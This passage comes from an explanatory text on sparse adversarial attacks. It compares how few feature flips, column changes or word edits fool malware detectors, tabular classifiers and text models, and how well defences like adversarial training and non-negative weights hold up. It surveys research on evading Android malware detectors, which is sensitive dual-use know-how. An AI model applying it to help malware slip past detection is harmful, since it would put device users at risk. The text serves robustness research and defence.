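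Stronger searches have since lowered the counts. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi adapted σ-zero to binary inputs and tested it on detectors that use 10,000 common features. The table compares an ordinary network with three trained on attacked examples. The last column gives the share of harmless apps that each detector wrongly flags when there is no attack.

| Detector | Median flips | Success within 10 flips | Success within 50 flips | Success with no limit | False alarms |
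|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4 | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| AT-rFGSM | 10 | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| AT-MaxMA | 30 | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 9.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 13 | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 10.4% |

The attack's rounding rule can switch features off as well as on, so an attacker who can only add features might need more flips. Adversarial training clearly helps at small budgets, but it doubles or triples the false alarms. Weak tests had made PAD-SMA, which combines adversarial training with a second network meant to detect suspicious inputs, look more robust than it is. In earlier evaluations, 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes each succeeded on less than 17% of malware, while the new attack succeeded on 94.6%. When the new attack ignored the second network, its success rate dropped to 3.3%, so the result depends on the attacker knowing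 about that network.

### When more can never be less

In the example above, additions work because harmless-looking features can cancel out suspicious ones in the sum. Ordinary neural networks also start with sums, so they have the same weakness. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested detectors on Android apps from 2022 to 2024, using attacks that could add up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps. Against an ordinary network, an attack with full access to the model succeeded on essentially all the malware the network had detected, and adding fragments at random succeeded on about half.

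The budget here counts fragments, each of which can add several features, so these attacks may change far more features than the attacks in the table do. With that many additions, the attack works much like a dense attack on an image. It succeeded every time against a linear detector designed to have evenly distributed weights, even though such weights helped Demontis and colleagues' spam filter.

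A detector can rule out add-only attacks completely if adding a feature never lowers its score. In a linear detector, this means no weight can be negative. None of the add-only attacks that Herzog and colleagues tried evaded a detector with this property.

The guarantee makes detection worse because harmless features can no longer count in an app's favour. When Herzog and colleagues made every weight in an ordinary network non-negative, its F1 score, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 37.5% to 13.1%. With a list of 10,000 features, for 32% of the malware samples there was a harmless app that had every feature the sample had. A detector of this type cannot flag such malware without flagging the harmless app too.

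The paper's own detector, MalSets, loses less. It converts each feature's text into a vector, keeps the largest value in each position instead of the sum, and applies non-negative weights only at the end. It can process any feature's text, not just features on a fixed list, which reduces the 32% to 3%. Its F1 score is 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the same design without the non-negative restriction. The strongest attack still evaded that unrestricted version 96.5% of the time, so taking the largest value was not enough on its own. The guarantee also covers only added features, so an attacker who can remove or disguise a suspicious feature may still lower the score.

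### From a feature list to a working program

Changing a list of features is much easier than producing a program that has those features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain that different programs can share one feature list, while some lists may match no working program. Code that adds one wanted feature may also bring in others, which they call side-effect features, and these can push the score back up. They set out four conditions for a realistic attack:

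- The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically.
- The program must keep its original behaviour.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive simple clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

Their own attack produced an evasive app for every malicious app they tested. They checked that the altered apps could be installed and started, which is a weak test of whether malware still does what its author intended. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks often produced apps that would not build or no longer behaved as before, so studies had overstated their success rates. However, *PAD* (2023) reports that side-effect features did not noticeably weaken attacks on one refined set of features.

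The median of four flips therefore measures how the detector responds to edited lists. The true number may be lower, because the search may have missed a smaller set of flips, or higher, because some of the edited lists may not correspond to any working app. The result is still good evidence that the detector's output depends on very few of its inputs.

### Tables

A table has a fixed set of columns, often of several types. A row about a bank customer might contain an age, an account balance, a job category and a yes-or-no answer about a mortgage. A single L-infinity limit makes little sense unless the columns share a common scale, because a change of 10 is large for an age and trivial for a balance. Counting changed columns avoids the problem of scale but treats all changes as equally easy, even though a loan applicant can easily ask for a smaller loan and cannot become ten years older.

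The number of changes also depends on whether we count table columns or the model's input features. Networks usually represent a category as a group of binary features, exactly one of which is 1. Changing a customer's job from "student" to "technician" changes one column but two features, because one goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. An attack that flips only one of them would give the customer two jobs or none.

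Columns can also depend on each other. If a bank has never contacted a customer, the outcome of the previous campaign for that customer must be "unknown". If every link on a web page is empty, 20% of them cannot lead to other sites. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), most earlier attacks on tables ignored such relationships, and many also ignored column types.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that takes all of this into account. The attack limits each change to an ordered column, such as age, to one thirtieth of the column's range, and tries to change as few columns as possible. It then uses a logic solver to repair any row that breaks rules learned from the training data. On three datasets with 10 to 13 columns, successful attacks that obeyed the rules changed 15% to 30% of the columns on average, or roughly two to four.

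The next table shows how enforcing the rules on a dataset of phishing websites affected the share of altered rows that both fooled the network and obeyed the rules.

| Attack | Ignoring the rules | Enforcing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 77.7% | 87.6% |

Projected gradient descent, the standard dense attack, almost always produced impossible rows when it ignored the rules. Enforcing the rules made every row valid, but about a third of the valid rows did not fool the network. Counting impossible rows as successes would overstate the attack's strength, while discarding them without trying to repair them would greatly overstate the network's robustness. CaFA did well even before repair, probably because changing fewer columns disturbs fewer of the relationships between them.

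"Valid" here means only that a row obeys the learned rules, which can miss many impossible rows. On a bank dataset, rules of the kind used for the phishing results caught only 7.9% of the rows that Ben-Tov and colleagues had deliberately made impossible. A newer type of rule caught 75.1% but also rejected 11.7% of genuine rows. The researchers therefore took 11 real phishing pages and tried to make the changes by hand. At best, they could alter about 55% of the pages to match the attack's output and evade the network. In this test, the newer rules did no better than keeping the number of changed columns small.

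The choice of attack matters at least as much for tables as for images. *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (2024) found that two gradient attacks designed to respect constraints raised the error rate by at most 11% on two datasets. A genetic search, which needs no gradients, was the most successful attack in 9 of 12 cases. Someone who ran only the gradient attacks on those two datasets might have concluded that the constraints kept the models safe.

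Percentages can also mislead when tables differ in width. In *TabAttackBench* (2025), Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack changed 5% to 28% of the features in a 50-feature dataset and 50% to 74% in smaller ones, including one with five features. The lower percentages can mean more changed features, since 5% to 28% of 50 is about 3 to 14, while 50% to 74% of five is about 3 or 4.

Changing a row may also change its correct label. Suppose a model predicts whether someone has a high income from their education, occupation and working hours. If "primary school" is changed to "doctorate", the row describes a different person, who may well earn more, so a new prediction would not be a mistake. The phishing results are better evidence of brittleness, because a phishing page remains a phishing page however many links it has.

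### Text

An attacker can change a film review by editing characters, replacing words or rewriting whole sentences. The first two are sparse changes, but comparing texts position by position can overcount them, because inserting or deleting a character shifts everything after it. Deleting the H from "Hello" leaves "ello", which differs from the original in four of the five positions. Researchers therefore use edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" as examples one edit from "Hello", and "Haloo" as an example two edits away.

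Language models add a third unit, the token, which can be a whole word or part of one. A misspelling can split one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. A one-letter change that a reader barely notices may therefore change the model's input a lot, whereas a pixel that turns from black to white is a large change for both a person and a model.

Word-level attacks usually try to preserve a text's meaning by using synonyms. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) considers the smallest case, in which the attacker can replace only one word. The replacement must change the classifier's answer but keep the sentence fluent and similar in meaning. The paper measures how capable each word is of flipping predictions and how well a classifier resists one-word changes overall.

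One word is therefore enough for some sentences, but the typical minimum for text depends heavily on which replacements count as preserving the meaning. If any replacement is allowed, "a wonderful film" can become "a dreadful film", which should flip a sentiment classifier's answer because the true label has changed. Even a one-letter edit can change the true label, as when "this film is now worth seeing" becomes "this film is not worth seeing". If only close synonyms are allowed, many sentences may have no successful one-word attack. A success rate for one-word changes also doesn't show how many changes the remaining sentences would take.

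People can still recognise nearly every photograph after ten pixels are altered, so researchers can allow any ten-pixel change with little risk of changing the correct label. Text has no equally safe number of edits, because changing one letter can turn "now" into "not" and reverse a sentence's meaning. Automatic measures of similarity can help, but someone still has to check the results.

When the edit budget is very small, a computer can check a classifier's robustness by trying every possible edit. A 100-character sentence written with 26 letters and a space has at most 5,427 one-character edits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 200,000 one-word replacements but about 19 billion two-word ones. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) presents a method intended to avoid this search by proving that the margin stays above zero for every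 text within k character edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) can give guarantees for either words or characters, depending on how the text is divided. Neither kind of guarantee helps much against an attacker who paraphrases the whole sentence, because paraphrasing changes most of the words while keeping the meaning.

### Comparing the counts

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network fails after a median of five to eight changed features, an ordinary malware detector after four, a table classifier after about two to four columns, and a text classifier sometimes after one word. All of these models can change their answer when most of the input stays the same, but these counts do not show which model is the most brittle.

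A pixel's colour value can take 256 levels, a malware feature can take two values, and a word has thousands of possible replacements. So four changes give an attacker very different amounts of freedom in each case. The CIFAR-10 attack could set any feature to any legal value, while CaFA had to follow learned rules and keep most of its changes small.

Converting the counts to shares of the input does not solve this. Four flips are 0.04% of a list of 10,000 features. If the detector's designers added 90,000 features that it did not use, the same four flips would be 0.004%, although the detector would be just as easy to fool. But four changes are about 6% of the 62 features that a malicious app had on average in Grosse and colleagues' data. The drop from more than ten additions in 2016 to four flips in 2025 also does not show that detectors have become weaker, because the data, the feature list,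 the search and the permitted changes all differ.

Comparisons are sounder when only the model changes. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests, adversarial training raised the median from 4 flips to between 10 and 30, a factor of 2.5 to 7.5. On CIFAR-10, cutting accuracy to 50% takes fewer than three pixels on an ordinary network and between 10 and 15 on the sAT network, which was trained against sparse attacks, a factor of at least three. These ratios don't depend on the unit, and they suggest that adversarial training brings broadly similar gains for apps and images. However, they depend on the attack finding nearly the smallest change for both models, and the earlier PAD-SMA results show that this assumption can fail badly for a defended model.
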